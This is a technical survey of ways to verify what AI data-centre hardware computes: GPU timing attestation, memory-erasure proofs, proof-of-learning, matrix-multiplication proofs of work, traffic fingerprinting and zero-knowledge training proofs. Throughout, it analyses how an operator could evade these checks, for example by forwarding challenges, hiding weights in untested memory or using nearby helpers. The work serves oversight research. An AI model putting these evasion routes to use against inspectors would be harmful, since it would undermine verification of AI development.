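Before these experiments, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) had used timing to check which code was running on an A100. In SAGE, a trusted program on the host sends the GPU a random challenge, and the GPU runs code that computes a checksum of itself. This code keeps nearly all of the GPU's circuits busy, so adding an instruction should slow it down.

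SAGE could detect a slowdown of less than 1%. Its unmodified code took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds over 100 runs. SAGE set the time limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds, which would wrongly reject about 0.5% of honest runs. With one extra instruction that did nothing, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, which was over the limit.

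This precision depended on the verifier knowing the exact GPU model and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the hardware and firmware are trustworthy and that the attacker is a remote intruder who can change only software. An AI operator who wants to deceive an inspector can change the hardware too, because the operator owns the machine. In the longer preprint, *SAGE* (2022), they also consider an attacker who forwards the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere, and they rely on network delay to reveal the forwarding. The margin is about two milliseconds, so this would work better against a GPU in another country than against one in the next rack.

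Even with trusted hardware, the prototype was incomplete. SAGE's code has to keep rewriting one of its own instructions to stop an attacker from running altered code while the checksum reads a clean copy. The version that did this used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which would make extra instructions harder to detect. The one-instruction result came from the version without rewriting. Another version used the GPU's full capacity, but a CPU then needed at least eight minutes to check a 12-second run.

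Monfared and colleagues drop the assumption of trusted hardware but make much weaker claims. They offer no cryptographic proof of correct execution. They also set no formal time limits for particular hardware and give no rates for false alarms or missed cheating, though they expect a verifier could estimate these for a given installation. Their experiments compare ordinary conditions, such as a GPU with and without a language model, and don't include a prover who has worked hard to answer on time.

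The missing error rates matter because a verifier would send many challenges. If it tested each of 4,000 H100s once a minute on average for ninety days, it would send about 518 million. At SAGE's false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 2.6 million honest answers would look suspicious. Even a rate of one in a million would produce more than 500 false alarms, and 550 trials are far too few to show that the rate is that low.

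## Test whether an AI machine's memory is full of known data

The residency test by Monfared and colleagues fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory, which leaves room for a smaller model. A proof of secure erasure is stricter because it tries to fill all of a machine's memory. The verifier chooses the data, the prover writes it to every location, and the verifier asks for the contents of random locations under a short deadline. If the machine keeps answering correctly and on time, it must be holding nearly all of the data, which leaves almost no room for anything else, such as the weights of an undeclared model.

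Perito and Tsudik introduced this test in 2010 as a way to clear malware from small devices before a software update. In their protocol, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device. Filling AI hardware this way takes a long time. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes tests by the engineering company Amodo Design and estimates that sending 500 terabytes, enough to fill a rack of servers, would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second.

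The alternative is to send a short seed and have the prover generate the data from it. The prover could then discard the data and regenerate whatever the verifier asks for, so the data has to be slow to recompute. In Argon2's time-memory tradeoff, keeping half the table made a prover only 1.5 times slower. The gap is much larger in an erasure test, because an honest prover only has to look up a stored value, which takes about 100 nanoseconds. With the settings Amodo used for server memory, rebuilding a missing value would take about 1.6 milliseconds, or 16,000 times as long. Even if the network added five microseconds to both, the honest prover would still answer hundreds of times faster.

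### Ruling out help from other machines

A prover could also cheat by forwarding each challenge to another machine that holds the data. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software-based protocol before 2019 assumed that the device had no outside contact during the test. To ensure this, someone would have to jam the device's radio or put it in a Faraday cage.

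In 2019 Trujillo-Rasua proposed timing the answers instead, so that a distant helper would be too slow. But quick answers weren't enough to make that protocol secure, because earlier challenges could reveal that the verifier would never ask for certain data, which the prover could then delete. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, gave the first protocols that have proven limits on cheating and don't require isolation. The main one works as follows:

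1. The verifier sends a fresh seed, which determines the hash function.
2. The prover computes the labels of an agreed graph and fills its memory with m of them.
3. The verifier picks one of the m labels at random, asks for it and times the answer. It repeats this for r rounds, with an independent choice each time.
4. The verifier accepts if every answer was correct and arrived before the deadline.

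The proof holds even if the prover has a helper with unlimited memory and computing power, as long as the helper is too far away to receive a challenge and return an answer before the deadline. Between rounds, the helper can rewrite everything in the device's memory. The protocol doesn't identify the device, so the verifier needs another way to know which device it is testing, such as looking at it.

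### A graph with many long paths

Bursuc and colleagues require the graph to have many long paths. Ordinary depth-robustness guarantees only one, and the verifier, which asks for one label at a time, would rarely pick the label at the end of it. For example, if an honest prover stores 1,000 labels and a cheating prover stores any 900 labels from anywhere in the graph, at least 100 of the 1,000 possible challenges must require the cheater to compute a chain of γ or more hashes. The designer chooses γ.

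The prover must also be able to compute the labels in little more memory than they finally occupy. Otherwise it could hide data in the extra working space. Earlier proofs of space, in which a prover shows that it has set aside storage, need working memory of order m log m to prove that m labels are stored. That is fine for a cloud server with memory to spare, but not for a test that has to fill the whole machine. One earlier erasure protocol could guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

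Bursuc and colleagues build their graph recursively from a single node. At each step, they take two copies of the current graph and join the first to the second through connectors. A connector is a network in which any group of inputs can reach any equally large group of outputs along paths that share no nodes, so a prover can't cut many connections by storing only a few labels inside it. The prover keeps labels only from the second copy, since these depend on long chains through the first. The connectors are butterfly networks, whose labels the prover can compute layer by layer, overwriting the old ones.

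The prover has to compute many labels that it doesn't keep. To store m = 2^k labels, it needs about

2 × (k² + k + 3) × m

hashes. This comes to 550 hashes per stored label for 65,536 labels, and about 2,100 for four billion.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let w be the length of a label in bits, M the number of bits that the cheating prover uses for its answers, and q the number of hashes it can compute before the deadline. If q is less than γ, then

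chance of passing r rounds ≤ (M′/m)^r + 2^(−w₀)

In the simpler of Bursuc and colleagues' two cases, M′ is the number of labels that fit into M bits, and w₀ equals w. For example, if malware occupies 6 kilobytes of a 100-kilobyte device, each round has at most a 94% chance of missing it. The chance that 112 rounds all miss it is at most about one in a thousand.

The proof is a thought experiment in which the cheating prover runs on every possible challenge at once, from the same stored data. Some labels will appear that the prover hasn't computed, so they must have come from storage. M bits can hold at most about M/w of these labels, as in Alwen and Serbinenko's proof. Because of the graph's structure, the remaining challenges take γ hashes in sequence, which the prover doesn't have time for.

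This simpler case assumes that the prover never guesses its answers or its inputs to the hash function, though it may still compress, cut up or combine labels. For a prover that may also guess, the proof counts each label as only w₀ = w − log m − log q bits. For an AI server with 130 gibibytes of memory, 256-bit labels and the 40,900 hashes allowed in Amodo's tests, w₀ is about 209. The theorem then gives no guarantee unless the prover keeps more than about 18% of the memory, or 24 gibibytes, for itself. This gap is a weakness in the proof, not a known attack, and Bursuc and colleagues leave closing it to future work.

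In their own trial, they simulated erasing only 32 kilobytes on a desktop computer, which took a quarter of a second. They estimated how long the timed rounds would take from other people's Bluetooth measurements.

### Amodo's tests on AI hardware

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory along with an attached disk. Amodo then moved to a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor.

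Their first estimate was that filling 130 gibibytes on the server as a single graph would take the prover about 61 hours. That much memory holds about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. Computing them would require 9.1 trillion hashes, nearly 2,100 for each label kept, at the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes per second.

Such a large graph has far longer paths than the test requires. The prover only has to be unable to rebuild a label before the deadline. Amodo assumed a round trip of one millisecond between verifier and prover, which gives

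q = 40.9 million hashes per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes

In their graph, γ has to be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. The engineers could therefore split the memory into chunks of at least 65,536 labels, or 2 mebibytes, and build a separate graph for each. Bursuc and colleagues had proved that separate graphs can be combined this way. The protected labels in each chunk add up, while the guaranteed path length stays the same.

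By their formula, smaller graphs reduce the hashing time for 130 gibibytes from 61 hours to about 16. The prover can also fill many chunks at once. If each of the 32 processor threads in the test ran at the measured rate, the job would take about half an hour. Meanwhile, the GPUs fill their own HBM.

From these tests, samdorey estimates the time for one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200, a newer system that combines CPUs with Blackwell GPUs:

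| What the prover fills | Estimated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 130 GiB, as one graph | 61 hours | measured hashing rate |
| GB200 tray without disks, in chunks | 43 minutes | scaled up from the H200 server |
| GB200 tray with 15 TB of disks | over 24 hours | scaled up from one 1 TB disk |

The disks are slow because of how they store data. Amodo's test disk wrote at its advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second for about the first 12 gibibytes, then slowed to 70–180 mebibytes per second. Filling one terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes. Writing to several disks in parallel might help, but Amodo has not tested that yet.

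The published times are corrected figures. Amodo's original analysis omitted part of the requirement that the prover store only labels that are hard to rebuild. For instance, the first label in a graph takes a single hash to compute, so a prover could discard it and recompute it on demand. An erasure test can therefore run smoothly and return all the right answers while giving much less assurance than its designers think, which is a good reason for outsiders to check the calculations.

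### How much margin the condition leaves

Rebuilding a label requires 65,536 hashes, only 1.6 times as many as the prover is assumed to be able to compute in the millisecond. A machine that computed a chain of hashes 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's server could rebuild a label in that time. The verifier therefore needs an upper bound on the speed of the prover's hardware, as it does when converting steps into time.

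Here, though, chunks of about a million labels would make γ 16 times as large and raise the margin to a factor of about 25. By Bursuc and colleagues' formula, the prover would have to compute only 54% more hashes. A deadline shorter than a millisecond would also help. samdorey calls one millisecond a safe overestimate, since data-centre switches add only microseconds.

The choice of hash function is a more difficult issue. Amodo uses BLAKE3, a standard cryptographic hash, for the GPU's memory, and a faster function built from the AES cipher for server memory and disks. The use of two functions is meant to stop the GPU from rebuilding labels for the CPU's memory, and vice versa. samdorey acknowledges that the AES-based function isn't a cryptographic hash but says it behaves enough like a random oracle. The post doesn't give enough support for this claim. Functions of this type are designed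 to look random to someone who doesn't know the key, but in this test the prover has to know everything needed to compute the labels. The theorem assumes a random oracle, so it doesn't automatically apply to this function.

Some memory will also escape the test, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to run the test. Amodo expects to reduce this untested memory to less than one gibibyte in total. For comparison, TinyLlama, the smallest language model in Monfared and colleagues' experiments, took up about two gigabytes. If a prover hid an extra gibibyte out of 130, the verifier would need about 600 random challenges to have a 99% chance of noticing, assuming that the prover doesn't guess.

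The verifier also has to compute the correct answers. Chunks let it recompute only the ones it plans to ask about, when it might otherwise have to compute most of the graph. Each chunk takes about 36 million hashes, or just under a second at Amodo's measured rate. Six hundred challenges in different chunks would take one thread about nine minutes, and the verifier can do this work in advance.

### When a neighbour answers just as fast

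Bursuc and colleagues assume any helper is far away, but in a data centre the most useful helper may be in the same rack. AI servers have very fast connections to each other, and many can use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory over the network without involving the other's processor.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya therefore suggests thinking in terms of "response-time domains". A domain consists of all the places from which data would arrive at times too close together for the verifier's measuring device to tell apart. Which places share a domain depends on where that device is and how precise it is.

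A read from a server's own DRAM takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while a full RDMA round trip to another server takes one to two microseconds. If the measuring device is right at the server's network connection and the software is well tuned, the timing noise should be between tens and a few hundred nanoseconds, so the verifier could in principle tell a local read from a remote one. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Placing a probe at every server would also be expensive.

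With a deadline of one millisecond, the domain would in principle extend about 100 kilometres, because light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, enough for a round trip. A helper in the next rack could easily respond in time. Amodo's millisecond is long enough to be a cautious limit on recomputation, but a verifier that waited that long would get almost no evidence of where the data was.

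To deal with this, the verifier can physically disconnect the machine from its neighbours during the test, which brings back the isolation that Bursuc and colleagues wanted to avoid. Or it can fill every memory in the domain at the same time. If it tested the 4,000 H100s in the earlier example one server at a time, the operator could move an undeclared model from server to server to avoid each test. Amodo's engineers also conclude that everything, including the disks, has to be full at once. They have not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

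Filling a whole domain works only if the verifier knows how much memory the domain contains. The operator can keep other data in any undeclared memory module or storage server. The evidence therefore includes the physical inspections that Cankaya assumes and limits on what the operator can connect to the machines.

### A snapshot of the machine

A passed test is evidence that the memory held known data when the challenges arrived, but not of what the machine did before then. Whether the operator had trained a model on it for ninety days, run inference or left it switched off, the memory would contain the same data an hour later. The test also does not show that the operator destroyed the memory's earlier contents, because there may be a copy outside the domain.

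Repeated tests can still make some violations harder. A training run has to carry its weights and other working data from one step to the next. If the verifier regularly wipes the machines and controls what the operator loads afterwards, an undeclared run loses its progress unless the operator can save that data elsewhere and bring it back. At 10 megabytes per second, moving one terabyte would take about 28 hours each way. samdorey therefore presents memory wipes as one part of a system that also records network traffic and recomputes samples of the declared work.

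The machine time lost to wiping depends mostly on the disks. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of a machine's time, not counting the time to reload its software and models. A 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work, so daily wipes would require the operator to keep the disks somewhere else.

### Memory exhaustion protocols

A more ambitious idea is to limit what a machine can do over a whole period. In a memory exhaustion protocol, the prover and verifier exchange messages over a set interval, after which the verifier either reports a violation or doesn't. An ideal protocol would catch forbidden work at least 99% of the time and never flag an honest prover. It would also at most double the time and memory that permitted work needs, apart from a fixed startup overhead. Theoretical models of such protocols appeared in December 2025, in unpolished work that its author expected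 to contain major errors.

The simplest model treats the prover as one abstract computer and ignores time. To check that the computer does nothing, the verifier fills 99% of its memory with random bits and asks for them back at the end. In between, the prover can compute in the remaining 1%. It can also use the full 99% as scratch space if it restores the original bits afterwards, which complexity theorists call catalytic computation. The author thinks catalytic computation probably doesn't help a cheater much, though the argument is only a sketch.

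If the verifier can time the replies, it can run a test closer to that of Bursuc and colleagues. The prover fills its memory with data that is slow to recompute. The verifier then sends a rapid series of challenges, each a short random string that the prover expands into a pattern selecting about half the bits in memory. The prover must reply with a single bit indicating whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each reply requires going through the whole memory, so the prover should have little time for anything else between challenges.

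A more realistic model gives the machine a GPU, a CPU and a disk. The prover could move some of the data to the disk, or let the CPU answer challenges while the GPU does something else. Using the disk would probably slow the answers enough to reveal the cheating. It is less certain that using the CPU would, so one suggestion is to replace the odd-or-even calculation with matrix multiplication, at which GPUs have a bigger advantage. The models don't yet cover several connected GPUs, the normal setup in a data centre.

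All of this concerns machines that are supposed to be idle. For a machine that is allowed to run a particular program, the verifier would scramble the contents of memory and supply a disguised version of the program that can work on the scrambled data. The prover could not then use the data for anything else. But disguising a program this thoroughly would slow it down enormously, and the scheme's security is a conjecture.

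The author also doubts that the problem is well motivated. Inspectors can tell from a large data centre's power use and cooling whether it is idle. If the United States and China wanted to run only an approved model, they could put the GPUs in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each machine together. The author thinks researchers should first look for a case where a software test would be better than such arrangements. One possible case is a state that won't move its chips abroad or let a rival's technicians configure them. Even then, the verifier would need inspectors on site to confirm how much memory there is and what it is connected to.

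## Link the evidence to a particular training or inference run

Neither a memory wipe nor a puzzle answer is evidence of which model the operator trained. The operator could return a correct answer every hour for ninety days, with the name of the declared run in every seed, by computing the answers on the servers' CPUs while the 4,000 H100s trained something else or sat idle.

Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025) describe a general form of this problem in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*. They consider a prover that does a useful computation and separately solves a hash puzzle to show that it has been working. If the puzzle takes a tenth as much work as the useful computation, an honest prover does 1.1 units of work. A prover that skips the useful computation does 0.1 units, one-eleventh as much, and has the same chance of convincing the verifier. A bigger puzzle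 narrows the gap but makes honest provers do more work. Even if the puzzle doubles the honest prover's work, a cheating prover can do only half as much work as an honest one.

To link evidence to a run, the verifier needs something that depends on the run's own data, such as its weights, training examples or network traffic.

### Which parts of AI work have to happen in order

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, works out how to change each weight to reduce the errors, and updates the weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give the basic rule as

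Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (gradient of the average error, calculated at Wᵢ₋₁)

Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, and η controls how much each step changes them. Each step needs the weights from the previous one, so the steps can't overlap. Within a step, each layer also has to wait for the layer before it.

But each step contains a huge amount of work that chips can share. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, trained GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. The model processed 8.8 billion tokens, but the chain of updates was only 18,000 long. The largest runs make thousands or millions of updates over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, according to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

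A run therefore can't be shorter than the number of steps multiplied by the minimum time per step. The same calculation applies to a puzzle, but the minimum is even harder to establish for a run because it depends on how many chips share the batch and how quickly they communicate. 18,000 steps take five hours at one second per step, but only half an hour at a tenth of a second. The operator also chooses the batch size, and doubling it halves the number of steps needed to get through the same data.

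Inference has a serial part too, because a language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a vendor's system that runs the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on one H100 and produces 53 tokens per second when handling one request at a time, or about 19 milliseconds per token. If each parameter takes two bytes, the weights occupy 62 gigabytes, and reading them once at the H100's advertised bandwidth takes 18.5 milliseconds. Bandwidth alone would then explain nearly all of the delay.

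Operators rarely run a chip this way. They usually group many requests into a batch, so the chip reads the weights once to produce a token for every request. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields four tokens on average, a 1,000-token answer takes 250 passes. The number of tokens a data centre produced is therefore poor evidence of how long it was running.

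### Why matrix multiplication doesn't wait for memory

Most of the arithmetic in both training and inference is matrix multiplication. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in a newer version of the paper with the same title, timed matrix multiplications of the sizes used in current language models. One of them, from Llama 3.3 70B, multiplies a 32,768 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. This takes 2.2 trillion multiplications of single numbers, which Nvidia's standard software completed in 3.5 milliseconds. A pointer chase on an H100 would complete only about 10,000 reads in that time.

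The difference comes from how the work divides up. If the chip splits the answer into tiles of 64 by 64 entries, there are 65,536 tiles, and it can compute them in any order. Each tile is the sum of 128 smaller products, so the longest chain of additions has 128 steps, while the whole computation has 8.4 million tile products. Every address is also fixed before the computation starts, so the chip can request data well before it needs it. Once the data arrives, the chip uses each entry of the first matrix in 8,192 multiplications and each entry of the second in 32,768.

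Large multiplications like these may not even be limited by bandwidth. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) monitored an Nvidia and an AMD GPU that were running little besides such multiplications. Both GPUs kept their computing units 95–100% busy while using less than 30% of their memory bandwidth.

A latency-bound puzzle measures memory latency, which hardly affects how fast a chip trains a model. A server CPU has lower memory latency than an H100, and the H100 has lower memory latency than Nvidia's newer and more powerful B200.

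### Training transcripts

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. In Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning scheme, the prover saves the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of which examples went into each batch. The verifier picks some of these checkpoints, repeats the training from each to the next, and compares the results with the saved weights. Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies.

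Jia and colleagues wanted a way to settle disputes about who trained a model and to check work outsourced to other people's computers. They also wanted forging a record to take at least as much work as training the model. Later researchers found ways to forge records in early proof-of-learning schemes.

In 2023 Choi and colleagues set the stricter goal of verifying which data produced a model. Their prover hands over a full transcript, consisting of the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. A hash of the dataset determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the prover has little freedom to choose them to fit a false account.

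A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore check whether the advantage for each part of the dataset is largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the examples at every checkpoint took 1.3% of the computation used for training. Retraining one of the 18 segments in their GPT-2 run would take almost 6%, so they reserve retraining for segments that look suspicious.

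These tests are statistical, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that they would defeat every forger. The tests can miss small amounts of undeclared data. They also don't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance. And the prover has to reveal its weights, data and code to the verifier, or at least to a secure facility that the verifier uses. A rival state is unlikely to agree to reveal them to the verifier directly.

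A transcript is evidence of how the data led to the weights, but not of which chips ran the computation. Shavit proposed firmware on each accelerator that occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its HBM. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to each saved copy. This would tie a particular H100 to a particular run. However, the scheme works only if the verifier can trust the firmware, and many chips already sold lack the security features this requires.

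Some of the continuing work on proof-of-learning is for cryptocurrencies. *SEDULity* (2025) describes a blockchain that adds pseudorandomness to the training steps, so that participants can't copy each other's work or submit the same work twice. A verifier can get much the same protection by using a fresh seed in each puzzle.

### Matrix multiplication as the proof of work

The matrix-multiplication probe that Monfared and colleagues ran on the H100 uses pseudorandom matrices, so all the arithmetic is overhead. Komargodski and colleagues let the prover use its own matrices and keep the answer. To multiply A by B, the prover does the following:

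1. It hashes a fresh seed together with A and B to get two matrices of random noise, E and F.
2. It multiplies A + E by B + F tile by tile and hashes the intermediate results. A hash below the target counts as a winning ticket.
3. It subtracts A × F + E × (B + F) from the result, which leaves A × B.

If the noise were completely random, the third step would take two more full multiplications, so the honest prover would do three times the necessary work. The scheme avoids this by making each noise matrix, E and F, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If the noise matrices have 8,192 rows and their factors are 64 entries thick, multiplying by one factor takes 1/128 as much work as a full multiplication.

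A prover could choose matrices full of zeros and would then only have to multiply the noise, which is easy because of its structure. To prevent this shortcut, the proof uses the intermediate results and not just the final product. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that, whatever the matrices contain, nobody can compute all the intermediate results much faster than by doing the full multiplication.

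In the 2026 benchmarks, the whole procedure took 7.8% to 34.3% longer than Nvidia's standard library. Compared with vLLM, widely used software for running language models, it ranged from 22% slower to 32% faster. The procedure works only with whole numbers so far. Some models use whole numbers for inference, but training normally uses floating-point numbers, and Komargodski and Weinstein list rounding errors as an open problem.

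A verifier that received enough winning tickets could estimate how much matrix arithmetic the prover had done since the seed arrived. This would leave out the chip's other work, though Komargodski and colleagues estimate that matrix multiplication makes up at least half of the computational load in training, and often 70–80%. More importantly, the scheme works the same way for any matrices, so the tickets are no evidence that the matrices came from a model.

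The cryptocurrency Pearl offers a practical test, because it uses the scheme to secure its blockchain. Its main network launched in late April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Basu wrote a program that multiplied random matrices and did no AI work. A mining pool, which combines the work of many participants, accepted all 44 of the program's solutions reported in the article. Basu also searched the most common mining program for text related to AI software and found none, but did find thousands of mining terms.

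Basu concludes that the network, with computing power equivalent to about 320,000 consumer GPUs, produces no useful AI computation. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because it covers one pool with about a fifth of the network's power, and a program can contain AI code without any recognisable text. But the program's low memory use also suggests that it wasn't running a large model, and the published protocol doesn't require participants to run one.

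The scheme gives better evidence of what kind of hardware was used than a memory puzzle does. Basu's program processed 10.6 million tiles per second on AMD's MI300X accelerator, more than 8,000 times the 1,283 per second it managed on an eight-core server CPU. Faster CPU code would reduce the gap, but a verifier could still be fairly confident that a high rate of tickets didn't come from a few CPUs. The verifier couldn't tell an H100 from another fast accelerator, though.

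The matrices could in principle link the evidence to a particular run, since the prover has to commit to them anyway. Basu suggests checking them against commitments that a model's developer has signed. Komargodski and colleagues point out that an operator can hash a model's weights in advance for inference. They also note that most matrices in a training step follow from earlier ones, so a commitment to the first layer could cover the rest. They suggest this to save time, but a verifier could also use it to check where the matrices came from. The verifier would then need a way to check the steps between multiplications, which the proof of work doesn't cover.

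### Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic

Traffic entering and leaving the data centre is another source of evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every connection between the AI machines and the outside world. It hashes the contents of all traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the contents. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and compare the results.

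For inference, this gives a direct link to the model. If an operator says that a certain model answered a certain prompt, the facility can run that model on that prompt and check whether it gives the recorded answer. Reproducing the answer exactly is difficult because AI software doesn't always give the same output for the same input, and Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to others.

Both sides need to be able to trust the hashes. The operator could hide messages in the timing of packets or in header fields that can take any value, so the device resets the timing and overwrites those fields. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers needed for this, so that neither controls them. The operator also worries that the device might leak secrets to the verifier, so a passive optical splitter lets the operator see everything the verifier receives and check that it consists only of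 the expected hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage would be a continuing expense. They describe 100 gigabits per second as typical for a link at the edge of a data centre. At full capacity, such a link carries about a petabyte a day in each direction. The operator would have to keep that data for as long as it wanted to be able to prove compliance.

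The hashes don't reveal what the machines compute internally. An operator could still train an undeclared model, but the device is meant to make it infeasible to send the results out through the monitored connections unnoticed. This assumes that physical monitoring rules out any other connection. The device also provides little detail about a declared training run, because most training traffic passes between machines inside the data centre. The researchers plan to cover taps on those internal links in later work.

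### Zero-knowledge proofs of training steps

Both replay and transcripts require the operator to hand over its data to someone. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting the operator prove to a verifier that it did a computation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce such a proof. Checking one takes seconds at most, but Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. The proof must cover every intermediate value, and for one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. Baker and colleagues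 put the overhead for training at a factor of around 500,000.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only random samples of the work. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training starts, the trainer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. At every training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results per layer and add them to a hash chain.
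3. Network taps hash the traffic between servers, which gives the auditor a record that the trainer didn't produce.
4. An auditor signs the end of the chain, and only then do random challenges select which steps and values to check.
5. The trainer repeats each selected step and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones and match the recorded traffic.

As with other random checks, if 1% of the values in a result are wrong, the probability that 4,605 checks all miss them is about 10⁻²⁰. That probability is for one result in one step, so the verifier still has to decide how many steps to open.

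The trainer can also commit in advance to a limit on total computation. Each proof then includes a running total, and the trainer can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit. This helps a verifier enforce a cap on training much more directly than any measurement of time would.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost to the trainer for a run the size of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta:

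| Extra work during training | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Computing the Merkle roots | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | under 0.1% |
| Total | about 2–10% |

Nobody has measured this total. The largest item comes from a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s and could be much higher in a real run. Large models often need several GPUs to share each layer's work, and existing settings that make this repeatable reduce the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64–89%. The researchers propose new software to avoid that loss.

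The design is less certain to work than the paper's title suggests. The researchers list 13 open problems and estimate that a working proof of concept would take about three years. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates how to change the weights. Earlier systems have done this for fine-tuning, but only after converting the model's arithmetic to a simpler form, whereas this design has to prove the floating-point calculations that the GPUs actually performed. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), and many of the most capable models depend on both.

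### What a minimum interval would add

A latency-bound proof could set a minimum time between two commitments. Suppose the operator commits to a checkpoint, uses its hash as the seed for a memory puzzle, and includes the answer in the next commitment. Nobody could make the second commitment before solving the puzzle. But an operator with faster hardware than the verifier assumed could finish a day-long puzzle in a few hours.

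If the first commitment were timestamped and the second included a beacon value from a day later, the verifier could be sure that at least a full day passed between them, whatever hardware the prover used. Neither this method nor a proof of sequential work is evidence that the H100s spent the day training.

A memory puzzle would add almost nothing to most of the methods in this section, because they already provide timing information. With traffic fingerprints, both sides receive the hashes at practically the same time and can timestamp them. In the zero-knowledge design, the auditor can note when each step's traffic passes the taps. For matrix multiplication as proof of work, the verifier knows when it sent the seed and when the tickets arrived.

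Training transcripts are the exception, because an operator might hand one over months after the run. A chain of puzzles inside the transcript would then be evidence that the operator hadn't made up the whole record just before an inspection. But regular timestamps would provide the same evidence with almost no overhead, and the site would only have to send out a short hash. The puzzles would be useful mainly at a site that couldn't send out even a hash.

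Proof of a minimum duration also does little to address the verifier's main worry, that the operator did more computing than it declared. Over ninety days, 4,000 H100s provide 8.64 million chip-hours. If transcripts and replay account for 8 million of them, proof that the full ninety days passed would not show how the remaining 640,000 were used, and those are enough to run the whole data centre for almost a week.
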